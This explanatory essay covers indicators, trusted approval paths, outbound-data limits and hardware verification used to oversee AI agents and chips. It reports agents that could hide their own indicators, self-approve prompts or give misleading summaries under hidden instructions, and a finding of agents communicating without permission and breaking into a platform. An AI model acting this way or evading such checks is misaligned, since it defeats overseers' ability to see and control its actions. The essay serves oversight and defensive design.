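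Some researchers doubt that cars need an explicit signal. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews work that includes a case for implicit signals, which the car gives by how it moves. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down can tell that it is probably going to stop, whoever is driving, while a turquoise lamp doesn't show whether the car has detected her.

A more serious objection is that the lamp could encourage other road users to interfere with the car. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, SAE acknowledged concerns that people might do this deliberately to test marked cars. A driver who knows that a car will always brake also has a reason to cut in front of it.

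*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which people bullied self-driving cars out of their right of way in a simplified driving task. When the car followed a policy that adapted to the bullying and punished it, repeat offences fell significantly. The experiment shows that some people will exploit a cautious car when they have nothing to lose, but not how often they would do so on a road, where they would risk a collision.

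In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, drivers in a simulator turned left through gaps in oncoming traffic moving at 14 metres per second. Researchers can compare the gaps that people accept in front of human-driven and automated cars. At that speed, someone who accepts a gap one second shorter leaves the oncoming car 14 metres less room. However, the automated cars were all yellow and had no visible driver, so a difference in behaviour could come from the colour, the empty seat or a belief about how the car drives.

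NHTSA sponsored an experiment on real roads because the effects of labelling a car as self-driving were unknown, and its 2026 proposal still lists a lack of information as a reason not to require lamps. The objection that people might exploit a labelled car is probably weakest for robotaxis, since bulky sensors and an empty driver's seat already identify many of them. It is stronger for an ordinary-looking saloon, which nobody would recognize as self-driving without the lamp. This risk is specific to showing that an AI is acting, because a person who learns that a camera is on can't usually do much to exploit it.

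### Borders, banners and takeover prompts

Computer agents have no motor to which an indicator lamp could be attached, so their makers put indicators on the screen. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, handed control back to the user when a website needed a password or payment details. It asked for approval before significant steps such as placing an order, and on some sensitive sites, such as email, it paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI said that Operator took no screenshots while the user had control, but this was a promise about software that a user entering a password could not check.

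Anthropic's Chrome extension has marked the page its Claude model is working on with a coloured glow and a stop button. Chrome shows its own banner when an extension takes control through the browser's debugging interface. The two signs appear together but come from different programs, which affects how far a user can rely on each.

| Who draws the sign | Who could imitate it | Who could hide it |
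|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program, inside a web page | Any web page | The agent's program, and possibly the page |
| The browser, outside the page | A page that fills the screen, or any program that can draw windows | A program that can alter the browser |
| The operating system | A program that fills the screen | An intruder who controls the kernel |
| Isolated code such as Apple's exclaves | A program that draws a similar mark elsewhere on the screen | Someone who controls the isolated code or what lies beneath it |

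If the agent's own program draws a glow on the screen, a user who returns to her desk can see that the agent is still working and that she shouldn't touch the mouse. The glow gives little protection if the agent misbehaves, because an agent that can run commands on the computer may be able to change the program that draws it. A browser banner is harder for the agent to alter, unless the user has also given the agent full access to her files.

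Moving the indicator into isolated code would make it harder to hide, but that code would have to detect that an agent was acting. Apple's exclaves can respond when an app requests the camera because the app has to use a fixed interface, but no such request precedes a click. An operating system could require agents to send their clicks through a dedicated interface, but a program that didn't declare itself an agent could still use the older routes, which screen readers and other tools for disabled people need. Many agents also act without clicking. For example, an agent can send email through the mail service's programming interface without opening a page on which a border could be shown.

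All these signs work only if someone looks at them. People often miss a signal right in front of them when they are busy with something else, which is when an agent is most useful.

### The trusted path

An approval prompt avoids this problem because the action waits until the user responds. But if the prompt is an ordinary window on a screen that the agent controls, the agent may be able to click "Approve" itself or cover the real prompt with a more harmless-looking one.

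The US Department of Defense addressed a version of this problem in its 1985 standard for rating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The standard defined a trusted path as a mechanism through which a person communicates directly with the trusted base. Only the person or the trusted base can activate it, and untrusted software can't imitate it. Systems rated B2, the third-highest class, were the lowest-rated that had to have a trusted path, and they needed it only for logging in. Systems rated B3 or higher also needed it for other sensitive operations, and it had to be unmistakably different from any other channel.

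The main threat at the time was the fake login screen. Someone leaves a program running on a shared terminal that looks like the login page, and the next user types her password into it. A secure attention key, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, defeats this attack because ordinary programs can't intercept it, so pressing it always brings up the system's own screen. But the trusted path protects the user only if she remembers to press the keys, and a fake screen can prompt for her password without them.

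Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018, extended the idea from logging in to approving a particular action. A payment might go like this:

1. The bank's app asks the phone to confirm a short text, such as "Pay Maria $100", and supplies a fresh random number from the bank.
2. A protected part of the phone, outside the main operating system, takes over the screen and displays the text.
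3. The user agrees by pressing a physical button.
4. The protected part signs the text and the random number with a key that works only after such a press.
5. The bank checks the signature and makes the payment.

An intruder who controls the kernel can block the approval prompt, but can't press the button or produce the signature. As long as the bank refuses to pay without a signature, blocking the prompt doesn't let the intruder make a payment. This is a considerable advantage over an indicator light, because an intruder who suppresses a light can act unseen.

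Protected Confirmation is also meant to show whether a person approved an action, rather than whether an agent is acting. For a payment, approval is usually the more useful thing to check, since the user doesn't much care which program filled in the form. There has been little opportunity to see how well the feature works in practice, though. Phone makers don't have to include it, so an app has to check whether each phone supports it and offer another method if not.

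In 2019, Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues published Fidelius, a research prototype meant to provide a trusted path on an ordinary desktop computer. They designed it to work even if an intruder controlled both the browser and the operating system. One small device sat between the keyboard and the computer and encrypted what the user typed, so that only an enclave in the processor could read it. Another sat between the computer and the display and added protected text to the picture. A light on each device showed when the protected mode was on.

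A password typed into Fidelius would be safe from an AI agent on the same computer, even one with kernel privileges. But if an intruder turns off the protected mode and displays a convincing copy of the form, the user's only warning is that the light is off, and she still has to notice that before she types. Fidelius also relied on Intel's enclave for consumer computers, which Intel has discontinued.

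Hardware wallets are probably the most common trusted path on sale today. They are small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency and have their own screen and buttons. When the computer prepares a payment, the wallet displays the amount and the recipient, and signs only if the owner presses a button. An intruder on the computer can propose any payment but can't change what the wallet displays, so the owner needs to trust only the device and its firmware.

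### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. They signed with hardware wallets, and all of them approved the transaction that led to the theft.

Investigators hired by Bybit found that the thieves had tampered with the website of Safe, whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet. The site showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts, but their devices received a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet, which let the thieves take the money. The devices displayed this transaction as technical data that the signers could barely interpret. People in the industry call approving a transaction in this form blind signing.

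The signatures were genuine and correctly showed that the right people had pressed the right buttons. No one had to steal a key or break into a hardware wallet. But the readable description came from a web page outside the trusted path, and the trusted path itself displayed only unreadable data. Having several signers didn't help much because they all relied on the same page.

The obvious remedy is for the device itself to translate the transaction into plain language, which wallet makers call clear signing. This works well for "send 5 ether to this address", but it is harder when a transaction runs an unfamiliar program, because someone has to write a reliable description of what the program does for the device to use.

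An AI agent's actions can be harder to show on a protected screen than a payment. A payment has an amount and a recipient, but an agent might ask permission to run a 200-line script or accept a 30-page contract. No small screen can show either in a form that a person could judge in a few seconds. Someone has to summarize the action, and the most convenient author is the agent the user is supposed to be checking. If hidden instructions have misled the agent, its summary may misstate what the user most needs to know, and the protected screen would display that false summary unaltered.

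Trusted approval therefore suits actions that the protected part can fully describe on its own in a short sentence. Payments often qualify, as do deleting an account or unlocking a door, but many of the tasks people want agents for do not.

### How often to ask

Even a readable prompt protects a user only if she reads it. If she spends ten minutes a day on approvals and needs 30 seconds to consider each one properly, she can check 20 requests. If the agent makes 200 a day, she will probably approve the rest by reflex, because nearly all of them are fine. If one of the 200 is harmful and looks like the others, she has at most a one in ten chance of examining it.

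Intruders already gain access by repeating approval requests until a user gives in. In September 2022, someone broke into Uber's systems after a contractor refused several requests to approve a login and then accepted one. The prompts had worked as designed. An AI agent that retries after every refusal could wear a user down in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

If the agent asks only about its 20 most consequential actions, the user can read every prompt, but the agent should not choose which 20. A fixed rule, such as asking about any payment above $50 or any message to a new recipient, is cruder than the agent's judgement but much harder to manipulate with hidden instructions. It will still miss some harm, since an agent could make many payments of $49.

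Limiting what an agent can access can remove more permission prompts than rationing the prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that restricting its coding agent to chosen folders and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. The agent didn't need to ask about actions that could do little damage. This is Anthropic's own figure and doesn't measure harm, but the approach leaves the user with fewer and more meaningful decisions.

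For payments, one approval can cover many actions. The user might use the trusted path once a week to let the agent spend up to $200 at three named shops. She can't stop individual purchases, but she can lose at most $200 a week. This protects her better than 40 prompts she doesn't read, provided the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't raise it.

An AI agent that runs on a server and has the user's ordinary password can bypass signed approvals and limits on its actions. If a bank accepts the password alone, it has no reason to ask for a signed approval and no limit to apply. To prevent this, the user would have to give the agent a separate credential with fewer rights, which many websites don't offer.

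## Showing that data is leaving

An AI agent can act without switching on any dedicated hardware, but it needs a cable or a radio to send data out of a building. An indicator on that connection works no matter which program sent the data, and many routers and servers already have one.

### What a network light can show

The light beside a network socket typically flickers when data passes through. A meter is more useful because it counts the bytes sent and received. If a home router sent out 40 gigabytes between two and three in the morning, a meter would show it, and the household would have reason to ask what was running.

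Neither the light nor the meter can show what the data is. Most programs encrypt what they send, so holiday photos going to a backup service and a stolen customer list look equally random on the cable. A meter can usually read the destination address, since the network needs it to deliver the data, but the address often belongs to a cloud company that hosts thousands of unrelated services.

Some companies route their staff's traffic through a machine that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again. This lets overseers see much more, but the machine holds everyone's messages in readable form and becomes another component that has to be trusted. It also can't read anything the sender encrypted separately.

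Even when data is readable, its contents don't show whether it may leave. An agent may have good reason to send a customer list to the company's accountant but not to a stranger. A company can approve some destinations and block the rest. That stops crude theft, but an agent that follows hidden instructions may still send the list through an approved mail service.

### Footage reviewed in Kenya

A lawsuit over Meta's smart glasses shows that people can learn little from a camera light about where the images go. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation based partly on interviews with workers at Sama, a company in Kenya that labelled data for Meta. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the workers described reviewing footage from the glasses that showed people changing clothes, using bathrooms and engaging in intimate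 activity.

The lawsuit, filed in a federal court in California in March, alleges that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors, who could view and label them for AI development. Some workers allegedly saw identifiable faces despite Meta's measures to anonymize the footage. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them.

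On 31 August the plaintiffs expanded the case to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but had appeared in recordings. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a wearer may have agreed to let Meta review what he shares with its AI, but the people in the picture may not have. In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded hasn't consented to having people overseas look at the images.

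Suppose a dinner guest sees the camera's light blink, knows what it means and doesn't mind. The light has worked perfectly, but it responds when the camera captures something, and the device can send the data later.

A second light wired to the glasses' radio wouldn't have helped her much. It would come on for music and phone calls as well as for pictures. It also couldn't show the transfer she would most object to, from Meta to a contractor, because that would happen on other machines. She could learn of it only if Meta or the contractor told her.

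### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A meter can reveal the theft of something very large, even though it can't identify data. The largest secret at an AI company is usually a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, explains that a thief with the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. It also notes that the most advanced models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

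The time needed to steal data is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 1 terabyte, while a file of passwords might be 2 kilobytes.

| | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 1 terabyte | About 28 hours | About 116 days |
| Passwords, 2 kilobytes | 0.0002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

At the slower speed, a security team has almost four months to notice that the model is being copied out, but the passwords are gone before anyone could look at the meter.

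Slowing the connection further isn't a practical way to protect the passwords. To make the file take a whole day to send, the company would have to allow only one byte every 43 seconds, and an ordinary email of 500 characters would then take six hours. Meters and speed limits are therefore suitable only for large secrets. Many secrets are smaller than people might expect. A list of 100,000 customers at 100 bytes each would leave in 100 seconds at the slower speed.

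Some of an AI company's own secrets are also small enough to leave without crossing a network, where a meter would not detect them. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins. A later RAND report warns that algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a company's methods, can leak through conversations or a screen that someone else can see.

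Messages between AI agents are also short. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published findings on OpenAI agents that had communicated without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Overseers needed to see this activity, but a count of bytes might well not reveal it.

### Fixed limits on outgoing data

Like a camera light, a meter helps only if someone is watching and reacts. A fixed limit works unattended, as a kill switch does. The essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* discusses capping the total data that can leave a company's inference servers, the machines that run a finished model for customers. If the cap were low enough, an intruder who controlled every one of those servers still couldn't get the model's weights out.

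Whether such a cap is practical depends on how much data the servers have to send anyway. Suppose a company sends its customers a million words a second, at six bytes a word, or 6 megabytes a second. A cap just high enough for this traffic would also let the whole 1-terabyte model out in about 46 hours.

But to steal it that fast, an intruder would have to use the entire connection, and customers would stop getting answers. An intruder who kept to 1 percent of the traffic would need about 193 days. The essay similarly argues that needing to control a substantial share of the outgoing traffic could be a serious obstacle, even where a strict cap isn't feasible.

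The margin is smaller for a service that sends out images or video, which take far more bytes than text and so need a higher limit. It also shrinks if a thief settles for a compressed copy of the model. The limit has to cover all outgoing connections combined, because a hundred connections limited to 100 kilobytes a second each can together carry 10 megabytes a second, which cuts the time from 116 days back to 28 hours.

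When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its models in May 2025, it said it had put preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

An intruder who controls the equipment that enforces a software limit can presumably raise that limit. A connection whose hardware can't go any faster avoids this problem, for the same reason that a light on the camera's power line resists an intruder in the kernel. But a hardware limit is much less convenient, because a company that wanted to move its own model to another site would have to wait 116 days or carry the model there on disks.

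### One-way links

A data diode is a connection that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical optical design, a single glass fibre runs from a light source on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. No software on either side can send data back, because the receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector.

On an ordinary connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and requests what hasn't. A diode blocks these replies, so the sender has to repeat everything or send extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. Many ordinary network programs need special software at each end to work across a diode.

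A diode that points into a secure building lets in software and customers' questions but nothing out. The model's answers still have to leave the building, so a designer can add a second diode pointing outwards and put the fixed limit on that one. The diodes don't check what the answers contain, but the designer doesn't have to worry that the incoming connection might also carry secrets out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites that use such diodes to protect trained models. The sites would also divide their systems into strictly separate parts and use mathematical proof to check the rules for exchanging data between them. They are meant to meet the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report, Level 5, which covers defense against top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

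RAND says companies could build these sites today with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software, and tight restrictions on who can enter. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it apparently doesn't expect most commercial services to run this way. One reason, according to RAND's earlier report, is that customers expect to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

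Such measures are also hard to add late, because rewiring a finished data centre takes longer than lowering a software limit, which a company can do in an afternoon. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which builds on RAND's levels, focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing the building and buying the hardware.

### Sealed devices on AI chips

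All these measures help a company protect its own secrets. A regulator checking on the company has less reason to trust the meters, because the company owns them and could alter them. Attestation provides a signed report of which program a chip has loaded, but physical attacks have already extracted the keys that authenticate these reports. Several proposals therefore put a separate sealed device beside the chip or on its cables.

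*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the most ambitious version, known as flexHEG. An AI chip and all its memory would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. It would work like this:

1. Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor examines the data and instructions, along with some of what is happening inside the AI chip.
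3. It produces a report, signs it and encrypts it for one recipient, such as the regulator.
4. If the parties have agreed to it, the processor also enforces rules, for instance by refusing to pass on work that breaks them.

Because the memory is inside the enclosure, an owner would have to get through the seal before trying the memory attacks that defeated existing secure enclaves. The design also avoids a problem with smart glasses, because a guarantee processor sends its signal down a cable and needs no outward-facing sensor. Power, cooling and data still have to get through the enclosure, so it can't be a plain sealed box.

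A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), separates the processor from the enclosure so that different parties can design and make them. That would matter to two rival countries, since neither would trust a device built entirely by the other. The report also calls for a processor that can withstand attacks that get past the enclosure and that contains a reliable clock for rules that depend on time.

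### Taps, power meters and people

FlexHEG would require new hardware around every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes combining six layers of checking, so that the scheme may still work if one fails. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices outside them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The scheme is meant for agreements between states about AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

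One of the outside devices is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. A copy of encrypted traffic doesn't show what the chips were doing, so under the scheme the company also declares which computations its chips performed. The overseer picks a few at random, and trusted equipment repeats them and compares the results with the recorded traffic.

The overseer needs to repeat only a small sample of the declared computations. If 1 percent of them are false, 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula is the same as for bystanders who might notice a recording light, but the assumption of independence is much safer here because the overseer chooses the checks at random. Getting the repeated computation to match is harder, since AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to reproducing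 a model's output exactly.

Re-running the declared work can't reveal chips that the company never declared, so the scheme also includes analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electric power. If the declared work should use 20 megawatts and the building draws 30, the other 10 need an explanation. They could be going to an inefficient cooling system or to training a second model. Like a network meter, a power meter shows how much activity there is but not what it is, so it can't distinguish between the two.

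### The Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law would show much less than any of these devices. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for such chips when companies export them.

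As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law. The day before, Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings Institution analyst who expects that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the defence money.

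The strictest option would have chips answer signals called "pings". In the usual version, a server at a known location sends a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied its key to another machine.

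The Act might not lead to an indicator in any chip. The version that a House committee passed in March also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can move things first. The March version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

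The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replies that Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that it could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster concedes that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

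Nvidia provided better evidence on 30 November that some form of tracking is feasible. Faisal reports that some of Nvidia's foreign cloud customers will have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which can keep track of chips so that the US government can audit them. The announcement doesn't show that tracking would still work if an owner tried to defeat it. An owner who controls the machine may be able to interfere with the software, although chips that stopped reporting would at least attract attention.

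Even a perfect location signal would not reveal Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely, by renting time on them in other countries' data centres, because the chips would be where they should be. This practice concerns Congress, and one of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, targets it separately.

### Cost, secrecy and seals that may not hold

Cost is the most straightforward objection to sealed devices. If an AI chip cost $30,000 and an enclosure with its own processor added $600, the increase would be only 2 percent, but it would come to $60 million for 100,000 chips. Technicians would also find sealed chips harder to repair, and a knock might trigger the enclosure's defenses and disable a working chip. The flexHEG proposal allows several chips to share an enclosure and a processor, which could reduce the cost, and taps can go on the cables of existing machines. The real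 cost is uncertain because no such device appears to be in mass production.

Companies and governments are likely to care more about secrecy. A guarantee processor can see everything that enters and leaves the chip, including model weights and customers' data, so a faulty or compromised one would be well suited to spying. Its designers propose to make it open-source, so that all sides can check what it does, and to have it encrypt its reports. It could then confirm that a company had kept to a rule without revealing the model. This handles the software well, but each side would still need a way to check that the chip it received matched the published design.

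Some people also fear that a device able to report could be made to accept commands. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches and back doors into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. This argument is much stronger against devices that enforce rules than against those that only report. A reporting device could send its messages out through a diode, so nobody could use that link to shut the chip down. But the overseer also couldn't send the device a fresh random number, and would have to rely on the device's own clock to tell whether a report was new.

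The hardest objection to answer is that the seals may not hold. A company or state that wanted to cheat would own the building, have years to work on the seals, and be able to practise on spare units. The companion report suggests certifying guarantee processors much as FIPS 140-3 certifies the hardware that guards secret keys. That would set a minimum standard, but a testing laboratory's certificate is limited evidence that the processors could withstand a well-funded state.

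Seals are more likely to work in a data centre than on smart glasses, because inspectors can visit, handle the devices and compare them with an untouched one. The scheme's layers also make violations harder to hide. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and each failed independently, a violation would escape all three one time in eight. But the layers might not be independent, because a government that can open a sealed enclosure without leaving a trace can probably also frighten whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or seriously tested.
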